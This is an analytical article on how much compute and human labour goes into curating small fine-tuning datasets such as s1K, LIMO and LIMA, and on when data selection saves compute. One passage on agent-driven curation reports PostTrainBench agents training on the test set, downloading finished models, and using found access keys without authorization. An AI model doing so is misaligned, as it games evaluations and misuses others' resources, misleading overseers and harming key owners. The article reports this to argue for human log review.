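| Grading: marks | at least 103,162, by Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3 × 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10¹⁹ |
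| Grading: subjects | at least 24,496 labels, by Claude 3.5 Sonnet | unknown, probably small |
| Trial runs: full pool | 394 H100-hours | about 2 × 10²⁰ |
| Trial runs: others | at least three, perhaps 7 H100-hours each | at least 10¹⁹ |
| Final training | 7 H100-hours | 4.6 × 10¹⁸ |

The ranges for Gemini and Claude both assume between 10 and 100 billion parameters per token. On that assumption, generation and grading together took between 2.5 and 17 times as much computation as the final run, not counting trial runs. Commentators based their estimates of the model's cost on the last row alone. Simon Willison, passing on notes by Tim Kellogg, put it at $6, and the textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) put it at "a few tens of dollars".

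A team that logs its own work needs none of these assumptions and can report the hours in a few lines, as two papers do. *MobileLLM-R1* (2025), on small reasoning models, gives processor-hours for each part of its curation, including about 200 for sampling representative examples and 6,200 for computing how much the data influenced the model. *Query-based Submodular Data Selection for Efficient Instruction Tuning* (2026) lists 304 hours for preliminary training and 48 hours for computing the features used for selection.

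### The LIMO funnel

The February 2025 version of LIMO had 817 problems, which Ye and colleagues said they had selected from "tens of millions". On 30 July 2025 they released a second version with 800 examples, along with a revised paper that gives more figures. Those figures describe the 800-example set and may not apply exactly to the original 817.

In the revised procedure, Ye and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct up to four attempts at each problem and discarded every problem it solved. A stronger model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, then attempted each remaining problem 32 times. Ye and colleagues kept the 2,125 problems that it solved one to three times.

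It takes many attempts to tell a very hard problem from one the model cannot solve at all. If a model solves a problem one time in 16 on average, it has a 77% chance of failing all four of four attempts, which would make the problem look impossible. With 32 attempts, the chance of failing every time drops to 13%.

Such precision takes a lot of compute. If the smaller model writes 1,000 tokens per attempt, four attempts at one problem take about 6 × 10¹³ FLOPs. The stronger model writes long reasoning traces. All the responses in the final set are shorter than 16,384 tokens, so 8,000 is a fair guess for an average attempt. At that length, 32 attempts at one problem take about 1.7 × 10¹⁶ FLOPs, or 270 times as much as the four short ones. The second filter therefore uses more compute than the first if at least 0.4% of the problems reach it.

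Next, three reasoning models each wrote several solutions to the 2,125 problems. If "several" means at least two, that makes at least 12,750 solutions, or about 16 for each one in the final set. After examining solutions together, the authors wrote a scoring rule that favors longer solutions and frequent use of certain words, such as "check", "perhaps" and "therefore". They used it to pick the best solution to each problem and then the 800 best pairs of problem and solution. Counting words takes almost no computation, so the final cut from 2,125 to 800, which produced the published count, took less computation than the earlier cuts.

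Final training made 15 passes through the 800 examples. This took 1.9 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs if examples averaged 8,000 tokens, and at most about 3.8 × 10¹⁹ if every example was as long as the limit allowed. The 32 attempts at each of the 2,125 problems that passed the second filter took about 3.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs, also assuming 8,000 tokens each. At that length, testing these problems took nearly twice as much compute as final training, not counting the problems that failed the filter.

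The revised paper also describes 19 training runs besides the headline one. Five used solutions of different quality, three used problems of different difficulty, four used other dataset sizes, and five used other base models. The remaining two used public datasets of about 100,000 examples for comparison. Together, the four runs with other dataset sizes used 5,200 examples under the same training recipe, 6.5 times the headline run's 800. One pass through the larger public dataset processes 114,000 examples, compared with 12,000 in all 15 passes of the headline run.

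Most of these runs look like tests of the finished method. The runs on dataset size are harder to classify, because Ye and colleagues report diminishing returns beyond 800 examples but do not say whether they chose 800 before or after seeing that result. If they chose it after, those runs were part of the curation.

### Whether LIMO's sources add up to its pool

A curation account should check any stated pool size against the sources named for it. Ye and colleagues name four datasets for LIMO. The title of the work they cite for NuminaMath-CoT gives 860,000 problems, and they put DeepScaleR at about 40,000. They give no sizes for the other two, MATH (a collection of competition problems) and past AIME papers, but the s1 pool contained 11,999 problems from MATH and 890 from AIME.

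These datasets contain about 913,000 problems in total, with fewer distinct problems if they overlap. The description names only one other source, "several questions" including Chinese exercises and examination papers from elementary school to university. Even if "tens of millions" is read cautiously as ten million, that source would have to supply more than nine million problems, over 90% of the pool.

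This is possible, because Chinese question banks can be very large, but "several questions" would be an odd description of almost the entire pool. The stated size might instead include duplicates or count something other than distinct problems. The revised paper does not give enough detail to tell which explanation is right.

The estimate depends heavily on the answer and on the share of problems that survived the first filter, which the paper does not report. The table uses the attempt lengths assumed above and counts all four attempts for every problem in the first filter, which somewhat overstates the work if the team stopped after a correct answer.

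| Problems in the pool | First filter (FLOPs) | Second filter if 1% survive | Second filter if 10% survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 913,000 (named datasets) | 5.6 × 10¹⁹ | 1.5 × 10²⁰ | 1.5 × 10²¹ |
| 10 million | 6.1 × 10²⁰ | 1.7 × 10²¹ | 1.7 × 10²² |
| 30 million | 1.8 × 10²¹ | 5.0 × 10²¹ | 5.0 × 10²² |

The two filters together took 11 times as much computation as final training in the lowest case and about 2,800 times as much in the highest. On H100s running at 20% of full speed, the filters would take between about 290 and 73,000 processor-hours. On 16 processors, the number the s1 team used for its final run, they would take between 18 hours and six months.

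The cases that require the most computation also fit poorly with the outcome. If 10% of 30 million problems had reached the second filter, the stronger model would have attempted three million, and only one in 1,400 would have fallen into the band of one to three successes. With the named datasets alone and the same survival rate, the figure is one in 43. It would be surprising if so few of the problems that a small model failed to solve were very hard but still solvable for a larger one. This suggests that the second filter ran on far fewer than three million problems, because the pool was smaller than stated, the first filter removed nearly everything, or the team made another cut it did not describe. The evidence is weak, since problems with wrong reference answers would never count as solved and could make up a large share of those that passed the first filter.

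Ye and colleagues presumably know how many problems entered the second filter, since they had to run the stronger model on each one. Publishing that number would narrow the estimate more than publishing the exact size of the original pool, because the second filter takes more machine work than the first in every row of the table.

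## Counting the hours people spend writing and choosing examples

Human work is harder to reconstruct than model calls, because a finished example looks the same whether it took five minutes or two hours to write. LIMA is a good first case because people did nearly all the work. Zhou and colleagues describe that work in detail and call it "laborious" and hard to scale up, but they don't report how many hours it took.

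### The kinds of work in LIMA

The slowest part was probably writing the 200 examples that the authors produced themselves. One group of them wrote 250 prompts inspired by their own interests and those of their friends, set 50 aside for development, and answered the other 200. The answers average 334 tokens, or roughly 250 words, and all had to share the tone of a helpful assistant. For 13 prompts that were toxic or malicious to some degree, the authors wrote partial or complete refusals and explained them.

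The paper's introduction describes 250 examples as manually written, but 50 of these came from Super-Natural Instructions, an existing collection of language tasks. The team picked 50 tasks, such as summarizing and paraphrasing, took one random example of each, and lightly edited some of them. Editing is much quicker than writing, so counting all 250 as written from scratch would overstate the amount of writing by a quarter.

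The 150 hand-picked Reddit examples are stories and poems from a forum where users write pieces based on each other's premises. The paper does not report how many posts its authors read to find 150 good ones, and the hours spent choosing them depend mostly on that number.

Scripts chose the remaining 600 examples, which came from Stack Exchange and wikiHow. They dropped Stack Exchange answers that were shorter than 1,200 characters or longer than 4,096, used the first person, or referred to other answers. The project's own human work here was deciding on such rules. The years of voting and moderation behind the answers count as inherited work.

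The thousand examples include six that the team added because an early version of LIMA could not reliably follow requests that specified the structure of the answer. The six examples contain such structures, and Zhou and colleagues report that they could "make or break" the ability. Noticing the problem may well have taken longer than producing the six examples.

Two further tasks changed none of the thousand examples. For the later version with 30 dialogues, the authors wrote 10 and edited 20 from Stack Exchange comment threads. They also chose among saved versions of the model by hand, using the 50 development prompts, because the usual automatic measure did not track the quality of the answers. Choosing a saved model is part of the elicitation effort (everything done to bring out the ability), though it is not curation.

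### Estimating the missing hours

The basic estimate multiplies the number of items people handled, including those they rejected, by the minutes per item. If each of LIMA's 200 answers took 20 to 60 minutes, together they took 67 to 200 hours. Those rates are guesses, and rates measured on similar work would be better.

*Better Technical Debt Detection via SURVEYing* (2019) estimates labelling time from a published rate of 10.3 seconds per item. For 62,275 comments in program code, this gives 178 hours, or 356 if a second reader verifies every label. Because the task is so tedious, the paper estimates that two full-time students might each manage only 20 productive hours a week and would need nearly two months.

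The closest measured rate for written answers comes from *WebGPT* (2021), in which contractors took about 15 minutes on average to demonstrate answering a question with a web browser. At that rate, LIMA's answers would have taken 50 hours, which is below the guessed range. The contractors had to look things up, which LIMA's answers may often not have required. But the contractors were also well practised, since five of the 56 produced about half the data. Fifteen minutes is therefore a reasonable lower end for LIMA, but probably not a typical figure.

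Shorter items take much less time to write. In *DRInQ* (2026), screened online workers took an average of 2 minutes and 4 seconds to write a brief conversational setting and an accompanying remark. At that rate, LIMA's 200 answers would take seven hours. That is not credible, because just typing a 250-word answer at 40 words a minute takes about six minutes, or 21 hours for all 200. The rate suits LIMA's prompts better, since they average 40 tokens.

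Readers may still be able to estimate time from a report that gives only payments. *Inferring Which Medical Treatments Work from Reports of Clinical Trials* (2019) reports that writing one prompt cost 99 cents and that the doctors who wrote the prompts earned $19.05 an hour, so each prompt took about 3.1 minutes. Other doctors took 2.54 minutes to answer it, and a verifier paid $16.25 an hour then checked the answer for 27 cents, or about one minute of work. Writing the prompt therefore took a little under half of the human time.

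*Help Me Write a Story* (2025) reports that reading and judging a story together with feedback on it took a median of 82.3 seconds. A mean would be better for estimating total hours, because a few slow items can add many hours without changing the median.

Published rates may also leave out the slowest items. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (2023) ignores annotation times under 20 seconds or over seven minutes. The seven-minute limit is sensible for summaries averaging 41 tokens, since someone who took half an hour had probably taken a break. The same limit would remove most of the real work on answers like LIMA's.

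With these rates, the estimate for LIMA looks like this:

| Work | Items | Minutes per item | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing prompts | 200 | 2–5 | 7–17 |
| Writing answers | 200 | 15–60 | 50–200 |
| Choosing Reddit posts | 150–1,500 read | 1.4 | 3–34 |
| Choosing and editing existing tasks | 50 | 2–10 | 2–8 |
| Designing the forum filters | – | – | 8–40 |
| **Total for the 1,000 examples** | | | **about 70–300** |
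| Composing and editing dialogues | 30 | 15–60 | 8–30 |
| Choosing a saved model | 300 answers read | 1.4 | 7 |

The figure for filters, one to five working days, is an assumption. The last row assumes one reader and one saved model for each pass from the fifth to the tenth. Writing answers makes up about two thirds of both the low and high totals, so a more accurate rate for that task would improve the estimate more than anything else.

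Even at modest wages, this labour costs far more than the final training run. *NorEval* (2025) paid people about $20 to $21 an hour to write prompts and responses in Norwegian, a task much like LIMA's. At that wage, 70 to 300 hours would cost $1,400 to $6,300. A final run of LIMA's size would cost $10 to $21 on H100s if it used them as efficiently as the s1K run did. Meta's researchers presumably earn much more than $21 an hour, which widens the gap.

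In *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, Zhu and Kang argue that human data also costs more than computation for the largest models. They cite a Bloomberg report that Scale AI, a data-labelling company, took in about $870 million in 2024 and expected $2 billion in 2025. These figures show how large the market is, but they cannot be converted into hours for any one dataset because a supplier's revenue comes from many customers and includes its profit margin.

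### Work that a rate per item misses

Recruiting and training writers takes time but adds no examples to the dataset. *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision* (2025) asked online workers to write responses to 1,000 instructions, and added three screening questions for every 15 instructions. That required about 200 extra answers, plus more to replace the work of people who failed the screening. The annotators for *NorEval* each wrote two practice pairs and got feedback from several of the paper's authors before starting on the real ones. Afterwards, they judged and edited each other's work.

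*WebGPT* gave prospective contractors a paid trial of a few hours. If each trial took three hours, the 56 contractors who contributed data spent 168 hours on trials, not counting applicants who dropped out. The researchers also did about 100 comparison tasks themselves to check agreement, which adds about 17 hours at the average of ten minutes per task.

*Memento No More* (2025), which trains AI agents using short written hints about their mistakes, gives the best breakdown of time per item. An expert spent about 19 minutes on each finished hint, including five finding the mistake by reading a failed attempt and two writing the hint. Most of the rest went to instructing a model to find similar mistakes and checking the results. The totals were 7.6 hours for 24 hints and 10.1 hours for 32. Timing only the writing would have given less than an hour for the 24 hints. These figures assume that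 the expert already knows the task and does something else while the models run.

Example counts mislead most when each example is very long. In *LIMI*, Xiao, Jiang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model on 78 examples of software development and research tasks, and they stress that a rival dataset has 10,000, or 128 times as many. The 78 examples average 42,400 tokens, and the longest is 152,000. They total about 3.3 million tokens, more than four times as much text as LIMA's 1,000 examples. One task is to build a board game in five stages, from drawing the board to programming an opponent that searches several moves ahead.

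Four PhD students worked through the 78 tasks with GPT-5, repeating each one until it succeeded. Xiao and colleagues do not report hours or the number of failed attempts. If each task took one to four hours of a student's attention, the examples took 78 to 312 hours, about as long as the entire LIMA dataset took.

Choosing the tasks took further work. Sixty came from developers and researchers. To find the other 18, the team sampled 10,000 proposed code changes from 100 popular software projects and had GPT-5 turn them into tasks. Four PhD students then evaluated the tasks' quality. This produced several thousand good tasks, from which the team chose the 18. Judging 1,000 candidates at 82 seconds each would take 23 hours, and judging 10,000 would take 229. The team plans to release the other tasks later, so counting all those hours toward the 78 examples would be unfair, but leaving them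 out would hide how the 18 were found.

### Deciding what a good example looks like

The human work behind LIMO is even harder to estimate. Ye and colleagues collected official solutions where they existed, added solutions by human experts and AI specialists, and generated more with several models. They do not say how many the experts wrote. One of their experiments uses 500 LIMO problems that had human-annotated solutions, so at least 500 of the 817 had one, but many of these may have been official solutions that the team did not have to write. At an hour per solution, writing 500 would take the experts 450 hours more than writing 50.

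All six authors then examined the correct solutions together to find what the best ones had in common. They concluded that good solutions give more detail at difficult steps, introduce ideas gradually and check intermediate results very often. They turned these observations into filters, some of them simple rules and some applied by a language model. Readers cannot tell from the scoring rule in the revised paper how long the six people spent developing it.

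If each author studied between 50 and 200 solutions for ten minutes apiece, the review would have taken between 50 and 200 person-hours, as much as writing all of LIMA's answers. That assumption has little support, because this kind of work has no natural item to count. The output is a sentence or two about quality, and the number of solutions the authors had to read first depends on how quickly they saw the pattern.

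Such work is also easy to leave out of a log. Much of it happens in meetings or while people are reading examples for some other reason. Rules that the team tried and dropped leave no trace in the dataset. Once a good rule exists, it tends to look obvious, so the people who wrote it may sincerely remember spending only an afternoon on it.

Researchers are likely to regard writing and choosing examples as thinking rather than data work, and their time is not invoiced. Reporting on human labour was poor even where the work was plainly labelling. *"Garbage In, Garbage Out" Revisited* (2021) found 45 machine learning papers with original human labelling, of which 31 did not report how the labellers were compensated. In another ten, the labellers were compensated with authorship.

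### Keeping a log

A log that people fill in during the work is much better than any of these estimates, and takes a few minutes a day. One line per person per session is enough. Each line needs to show who did the work, their level of skill, the task, the hours, and how many items they looked at and rejected. The entries below are invented:

| Who | Skill | Task | Hours | Items seen | Items rejected |
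|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Mathematics PhD student | Writing solutions | 3.0 | 5 | 1 |
| B | Undergraduate | Checking formatting | 1.5 | 120 | 35 |
| A, B, C | Mixed | Agreeing on what makes a good solution | 6.0 | 20 | – |
| C | Research engineer | Revising the filter after a trial run | 4.0 | 200 | 60 |

A practical procedure is:

1. Open the log before anyone writes or reads the first example, since the early reading is when people form their idea of quality.
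2. Fix a short list of tasks, such as training, writing, editing, choosing, checking and rule-finding, so that the hours can be added up by task.
3. Enter meetings as the number of people times the length. The third line of the table is a two-hour meeting of three people.
4. Keep the hours for rejected items. If A threw away one solution in five, the three hours still produced only four.
5. Put the written guidelines under version control, and enter the hours behind each change, including changes that the team later reverses.

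A team that finds this too much work can time a random sample of 30 items for each task and multiply the average time by the total number of items. That works for writing and checking, but not for rule-finding, which the team has to log as it happens.

Some automated systems already keep the kind of record that rule-finding needs, and few human teams keep one as complete. *AutoSFT* (He, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of AI agents that repeatedly revises a fine-tuning dataset. Before each training run, the agents must write down what they plan to change and why it should help. Afterwards they add their verdict and what they learned. They also record the proposals they rejected. They cannot edit earlier entries, so they cannot adjust a prediction to fit the result.

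### When agents do the curation

In 2026, AI agents took over a growing share of this work. *PostTrainBench* (2026) gives an agent a base model, a target test and ten hours on one H100, and the agent must find data and train the model itself. In March, the best agent averaged 23.2%, while the official instruction-tuned models averaged 51.1%. By November, the best general-purpose agent in *TrainExplorer* (2026) scored 36.5% on one of PostTrainBench's base models, while the official instruction-tuned version of that model scored 44.8%. The two results cover different sets of models, so comparing them may somewhat overstate how much the gap narrowed.

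Data selection alone is easier to automate. Kang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?*, asked coding agents to choose 10,000 examples from a pool of 665,000 for training a model that answers questions about images. Within ten attempts, Claude Code reached an average score of 33.7, slightly above the 33.3 of the best published method designed for the task. Average scores kept rising up to 50 attempts. Every attempt trains and tests a model, so a session of 50 adds 50 training runs to the curation effort but no hours of people reading examples.

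Agents have also begun to find the rules for choosing data. In *ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026), an agent writes its own principles, collects public datasets that fit them, trains a model, and revises the principles based on the scores. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) lists several other systems from the same year that search for or generate training data in a similar loop.

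This work is measured in tokens instead of hours. He and colleagues estimate that their agents and the model that generates new examples together consume about 260 million tokens in a single round of revision. That is more than Gemini wrote for the entire s1K pool, although the figure includes text the models read as well as wrote. A round costs about $95. A run of 20 rounds costs about $1,900 and uses about 130 GPU-hours, and all the experiments in the paper together cost roughly $10,000 and used roughly 1,000 GPU-hours. At the *NorEval* wage, $1,900 would pay for about 90 hours of work, more than the low estimate for all of LIMA.

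Using agents to curate data reduces the hours people spend but does not eliminate them. Without detailed instructions, the agents that Kang and colleagues tested mostly adjusted the proportions of different sources. The best result rose from 34.0 to 34.9 when people designed instructions that required the agent to adapt a published method at each attempt. The agents in AutoSFT work from 13 written procedures, but the paper's resource estimate covers only GPU-hours, tokens and dollars and omits the time its authors spent designing the system.

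People also need to check what the agents did, and the hours they spend checking should be counted too. In *PostTrainBench*, agents sometimes trained on the test set or downloaded a finished model instead of training their own. Some used access keys they had found to generate training data without authorization, and the key's owner would be charged for it. A team that counts tokens from its own invoices would miss these, so someone has to read the agents' logs.

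## Comparing the cost of selection with the training it saves

Training on 1,000 examples instead of 59,000 saves nearly all of the training computation, and papers on small datasets often present this as a practical benefit. But the team usually has to run a model over all 59,000 examples first to find the 1,000. Whether this selection step takes more computation than it saves depends on a few quantities that most papers report.

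### A rule of thumb

Suppose the model to be trained has N parameters and every example is L tokens long. A scoring model with m times as many parameters makes f forward passes over a pool of P examples. (In a forward pass, a model reads a text and computes its predictions without adjusting anything.) At two FLOPs per parameter for each token, selection costs

2 · mN · f · P · L.

Training costs six, so a final run that makes e passes through D examples costs

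6 · N · e · D · L.

Dividing the first by the second cancels N and L:

selection / training = f·m·P / (3·e·D).

If the pool is 59 times as large as the final set, as in s1K, selecting examples with one forward pass by a model of the same size takes about ten times as much compute as two passes of training on the final set. The ratio is 59/6 because a training pass takes about three times as much compute per example as a forward pass.

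- f is 1 for a method that only checks how predictable the scoring model finds each example. It is 3 for a method that works out how training on the example would change the model, since the backward step takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass.
- m is 0.1 if a 7-billion-parameter model scores examples for a 70-billion-parameter one.
- P/D is the number of candidates per selected example. Enlarging the pool adds scoring work but leaves the final run unchanged, so it always raises the ratio.
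- e is the number of passes in the final run. With LIMA's 15 passes, the ratio would drop from ten to 1.3, but only because training would cost more.

Whether a ratio of ten is bad depends on what the team would otherwise have done. The table gives the compute used by four plans for the same pool, measured in forward passes by the trained model. Training on an example once counts as three forward passes, and every plan trains for two epochs.

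| Plan | Cost |
|---|---|
| Train on 1,000 random examples | 6,000 |
| Score all 59,000 and train on the best 1,000 | 65,000 |
| Train on about 10,800 random examples | 65,000 |
| Train on all 59,000 | 354,000 |

Selecting 1,000 examples and training on them takes 11 times as much computation as training on a random 1,000, but 82% less than training on everything. Papers usually report the second comparison. The third row is the hardest test for a selection method, because a team that skips scoring can use the same computation to train on nearly 11 times as many examples.

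Selection followed by training takes less compute than training on the whole pool only if f·m is less than 3·e·(1 − D/P). A method with f = 3 cannot meet this condition if the scoring model is full size and training takes one pass, however few examples it selects. A smaller scoring model makes the condition easier to meet. *SPICE* (2026), which selects examples by their gradients, reports that selection and training together took less time than training on the full dataset, and that smaller scoring models preserved performance with less compute.

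### Where the rule breaks

The rule assumes that the scoring model processes texts as long as the training examples, which was not the case for s1K's difficulty filter. For the Qwen models' attempts, the rule gives a ratio of 4.2. The earlier token-based estimate was about 0.9 because it used an assumed 1,000 tokens per attempt, while the training examples average 4,700. Multiplying the rule's result by 1,000/4,700 removes the discrepancy.

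Repeated attempts increase the compute used for selection. LIMO's second filter made 32 attempts at each problem it received, so f was 32 at that stage. A preference for long examples also distorts the ratio. The final run takes more compute, so selection looks smaller by comparison even though it takes the same amount.

The rule can fail badly when the team has to generate the candidates. In *The Best Instruction-Tuning Data are Those That Fit*, Zhang, Dai and Peng (2025) propose GRAPE, which collects several responses to each instruction and keeps the one to which the model to be trained assigns the highest probability. They point out that selection requires only a forward pass through the candidates. In their first experiment, though, they also had six models write about ten additional responses for each of roughly 80,800 instructions. Writing one response with the largest of these models,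 which has 405 billion parameters, takes as much computation as training an 8-billion-parameter model on that response for 17 passes. Their second experiment used only existing responses from public datasets, so the forward pass was most of the computation needed for selection.

### Selection under a fixed compute budget

Yin and Rush (2024), in *Compute-Constrained Data Selection*, put selection and training into one budget. The usual way to compare selection methods is to let each choose the same number of examples and see which trained model scores best. They replaced that limit with one on total computation:

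C_train(S) + Σ C_score(x) ≤ K

S is the selected set, K is the budget, and the sum covers every example x in the pool, including those the method rejects. A method that uses more of K for selection leaves less for training, so it has to make up for training on fewer examples.

They compared four classes of method. All four look for training examples that suit a target task, which a small validation set represents.

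Lexicon-based methods count the words that a candidate shares with the validation examples. Embedding-based methods use a small model to turn each text into a list of numbers, then find candidates whose numbers resemble those of the validation examples. Perplexity-based methods measure how well a language model predicts each candidate. Gradient-based methods compare how training on a candidate would change the model with the change that would help on the validation set. The gradient-based method tested was LESS.

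The table shows their estimates for a pool of 95.7 million tokens and a 7-billion-parameter scoring model (220 million parameters for the embedding method). The last two columns divide those estimates by the cost of training a 7-billion-parameter model for one pass.

| Method class | Forward passes per example | Selection FLOPs | Relative to training on 5% of the pool | Relative to training on the whole pool |
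|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexicon | about 0 | 1 × 10⁸ | about 0 | about 0 |
| Embedding | near 0 | 4.4 × 10¹⁶ | 0.2 | 0.01 |
| Perplexity | 1 | 1.53 × 10¹⁸ | 6.8 | 0.34 |
| Gradient (LESS) | 3 | 8.27 × 10¹⁸ | 37 | 1.8 |

Yin and Rush trained more than 600 models, from 7 to 70 billion parameters, on between 2.5% and 100% of the pool. They tested them on general knowledge, difficult reasoning and instruction following. When they fixed only the amount of training data, LESS consistently did best, followed by the perplexity method. When they fixed total computation, the lexicon and embedding methods, which need little computation, did best for models of 7 and 13 billion parameters. The methods that needed more computation chose better examples, but the improvement was too small to make up for this.

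At 70 billion parameters the result changed, because a 7-billion-parameter model still did the scoring. Both expensive methods then beat the cheap ones once the training set exceeded about 5% of the pool. To find where the balance shifts, Yin and Rush fitted a curve to each method's results:

score = S₀ + (S_max − S₀) · (1 − e^(−λC/C_full))

Here S₀ is the score before training, S_max is the highest attainable score, C is the computation spent on selection and training, and C_full is the computation needed to train on the whole pool. A larger λ means that a method's performance rises faster with added computation. They extrapolated from the models of 7 and 13 billion parameters and concluded that the trained model must be about 5 times as large as the scoring model for perplexity selection to break even, and about 10 times as large for gradient selection.

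The 70-billion-parameter runs support the tenfold ratio directly. The fivefold ratio corresponds to a model of about 35 billion parameters, a size the researchers did not train, so it depends entirely on the fitted curve. The fit also assumes that every method levels off at the score reached by training on the whole pool, which undervalues selection when a chosen subset beats the full pool. The researchers made only one pass through the data in their runs, and they acknowledge that repeating selected examples might help.

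A more recent comparison, *Pick the Mixture, Not the Samples* (2026), also found that gradient selection takes a lot of compute. It reports the total GPU-hours for choosing 1,000 of 50,000 examples and training an 8-billion-parameter model on them. LESS took 70.58 GPU-hours, while training on all 50,000 examples took 29.17 and scored the same. Stratified sampling, which draws examples at random from each subject area, took 0.58 GPU-hours and scored higher than either. These totals include five training runs with different random seeds. The gap between LESS and full training would be wider for a team that trains only once, at about 70 GPU-hours for LESS and 6 for full training.

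### Larger pools and larger selections

Most selection studies choose about 10,000 examples from a pool of 100,000 to 200,000. In *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning*, Ivison, Zhang and colleagues (2025) selected up to 2.5 million examples from pools of up to 5.8 million. They give a formula for each method's compute cost, based on the sizes of the model, the pool and the selected set. For LESS, the formula includes computing gradients at three saved versions of the model, which is equivalent to nine forward passes per example. Yin and Rush classify LESS as needing three forward passes per example, but their FLOP estimate works out at about 5.4. A report on a dataset selected with LESS should therefore state how many versions of the model were used to score the examples.

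For methods that make a single pass, the paper gives the selection term as 2 · 2,048 · 2NP, assuming 2,048 tokens per example. This is twice the compute of one forward pass, and the paper does not explain the extra factor of 2. It may have come from the training term, where a 2 stands for the two passes of training. The table uses the rule of thumb, which omits the extra factor, so doubling its one-pass column gives the values from the paper's formula.

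| Pool | Selected | Selection / training, one pass | Selection / training, LESS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 10,000 | 3.3 | 30 |
| 5.8 million | 10,000 | 97 | 873 |
| 5.8 million | 326,000 | 3.0 | 27 |
| 5.8 million | 2.5 million | 0.4 | 3.5 |

Running LESS on the large pool would have exceeded Ivison and colleagues' computing budget, so they did not do it. Their measured times suggest the rule is roughly right for single-pass methods. Scoring a pool of 4.8 million examples took 87 hours on H100 processors, and training on 10,000 examples took about half an hour. Scoring therefore took about 170 times as long as training, while the rule gives a ratio of 80 and the printed formula gives 160. Training on 2.5 million examples took 496 H100-hours, so at that scale scoring the pool would add only about a fifth to the training time.

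When selecting 10,000 examples, four of the methods did worse with a pool of 5.8 million candidates than with 200,000, despite scoring 29 times as many. The average for one of them, IFD, fell from 38.7 to 35.8. The best method, RDS+, improved from 46.4 to 50.5. It compares texts by the internal states that a language model computes while processing them, which takes one forward pass per example.

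When Ivison and colleagues counted the compute used for selection, RDS+ outperformed random selection only at about 326,000 selected examples or more. At that size it scored 50.8 on average, compared with 50.9 for training on the whole pool. Selection and training together used 22% of the compute needed for full training, or 39% by the printed formula. The model trained on more than a million selected examples outperformed the one trained on the whole pool, which contradicts Yin and Rush's assumption that full training sets the upper limit on performance.

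The two studies disagree less than they may seem to, since Yin and Rush also found that methods using little compute can be worthwhile. RDS+ had the advantages of two training passes and a single selection that served seven tests. But a dataset of a thousand examples is far below the size at which RDS+ became worthwhile, and selecting it takes a correspondingly large amount of compute relative to training.

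The scoring model can also be much smaller than the trained one. Ivison and colleagues trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on examples selected by a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and the trained model averaged 82.7. With the best of the eight selectors they tried, which also had 70 billion parameters, the average was 83.2. The small selector used about 2% as much computation, and the resulting average was half a point lower.

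### Sharing the cost over several tasks

If the team reuses one scoring pass for T datasets, each dataset accounts for 1/T of the scoring compute, and the rule becomes f·m·P / (3·e·D·T). Gradient selection is well suited to reuse because the gradients for the pool take most of the compute and do not depend on the target task. For each new task, the team only computes gradients for a small validation set and compares them with the stored ones.

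Yin and Rush measured how many tasks must share the work of selection before LESS matches the best results available for the same computation. With a 7-billion-parameter model and the general-knowledge test, LESS matched those results at 10 tasks and exceeded them at 20. Most of their other settings required fewer tasks. With a 13-billion-parameter model, LESS matched the best results at 5 tasks and exceeded them at 10, and on instruction following it matched them at 2.

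These figures are consistent with the tenfold size ratio. When the compute for LESS is divided among 10 tasks, each task's share is 18% of a full training pass over the pool. When LESS is used once for a 70-billion-parameter model, it takes 17%. In both cases, gradient selection starts to save compute overall when it takes somewhat less than a fifth of the compute of a full pass.

A team that needs one dataset for one ability has T = 1 and bears the full selection effort. Publishing a dataset spreads that effort over everyone who downloads it, but only if the selection suits other models. RDS+ selections transferred well between model families. GRAPE is designed to choose different responses for different models, so each new model requires another pass over the candidates.

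Shared costs are also easy to leave out entirely. *HARP* (2026), for example, describes organising its pool into a hierarchy as a one-time shared cost and excludes that cost from its comparison of methods.

### From tokens saved to processor-hours saved

Savings in training data usually shrink once the effort of selection is counted. *Fisher-Guided Submodular Data Selection for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports all the figures needed to work out by how much. The paper studies continued pretraining, in which developers train an existing model on a large amount of raw text from a new field, so its numbers may not apply to fine-tuning on a thousand examples.

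Zhao and colleagues studied how to train a model in medicine, where the main risk was that it would forget general abilities. They selected documents by estimating which parameters the model's existing abilities depend on most, and compared this with replay, which mixes general text into the training data to prevent forgetting. A model with 1.1 billion parameters did better on medical tests and forgot less after training on 1 billion selected tokens than after training on 10 billion tokens with replay.

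| | Replay, 10 billion tokens | Selection, 1 billion tokens | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training tokens | 10 billion | 1 billion | 10-fold |
| FLOPs, including selection | 6.2 × 10¹⁹ | 1.1 × 10¹⁹ | 5.7-fold |
| GPU-hours, including selection | 271.4 | 69.3 | 3.9-fold |

The saving falls from 10-fold to 5.7-fold because the method processes many documents it then discards. It falls further, to 3.9-fold, because selection used the processors less efficiently than training did, a loss that a count of FLOPs would not show. One stage computed gradients for a single document at a time and performed only about 22% as much arithmetic per hour as the final training run.

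At the study's default budget of 4 billion selected tokens, the savings were just 1.7-fold in FLOPs and 1.5-fold in GPU-hours. Selection took 76.5 of the 184 GPU-hours (42%). If training time is proportional to the number of tokens, selection took about 60% of the GPU-hours at the smaller budget, where the token saving looks most impressive.

The tenfold figure also depends on a weak baseline. At every budget, replay left the model worse at the medical tests than it was before training, so the comparison does not show how many unselected tokens would produce the same medical improvement.

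Selection can take most of the time in ordinary pretraining as well. *DAiSy* (2026) reports that the MATES method used 37.0 of its 66.5 GPU-hours to tune its selector and score documents, so the whole procedure took 2.3 times as many GPU-hours as plain training. The paper's own method reuses computation already done in training steps and adds about 5.6% to the FLOPs.

### Selection that begins with a full training run

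Some methods choose a subset based on how a model learns from the whole pool, so selection takes at least one full training run. The first team to use such a method saves computation only if it does that run with a smaller model or shares the result. Most of the selection methods that *TRIM* (2025) compares for fine-tuning need a preliminary run of 1.41 hours on one processor, but one called S2L has to train on the full dataset first, which takes 27.96 hours.

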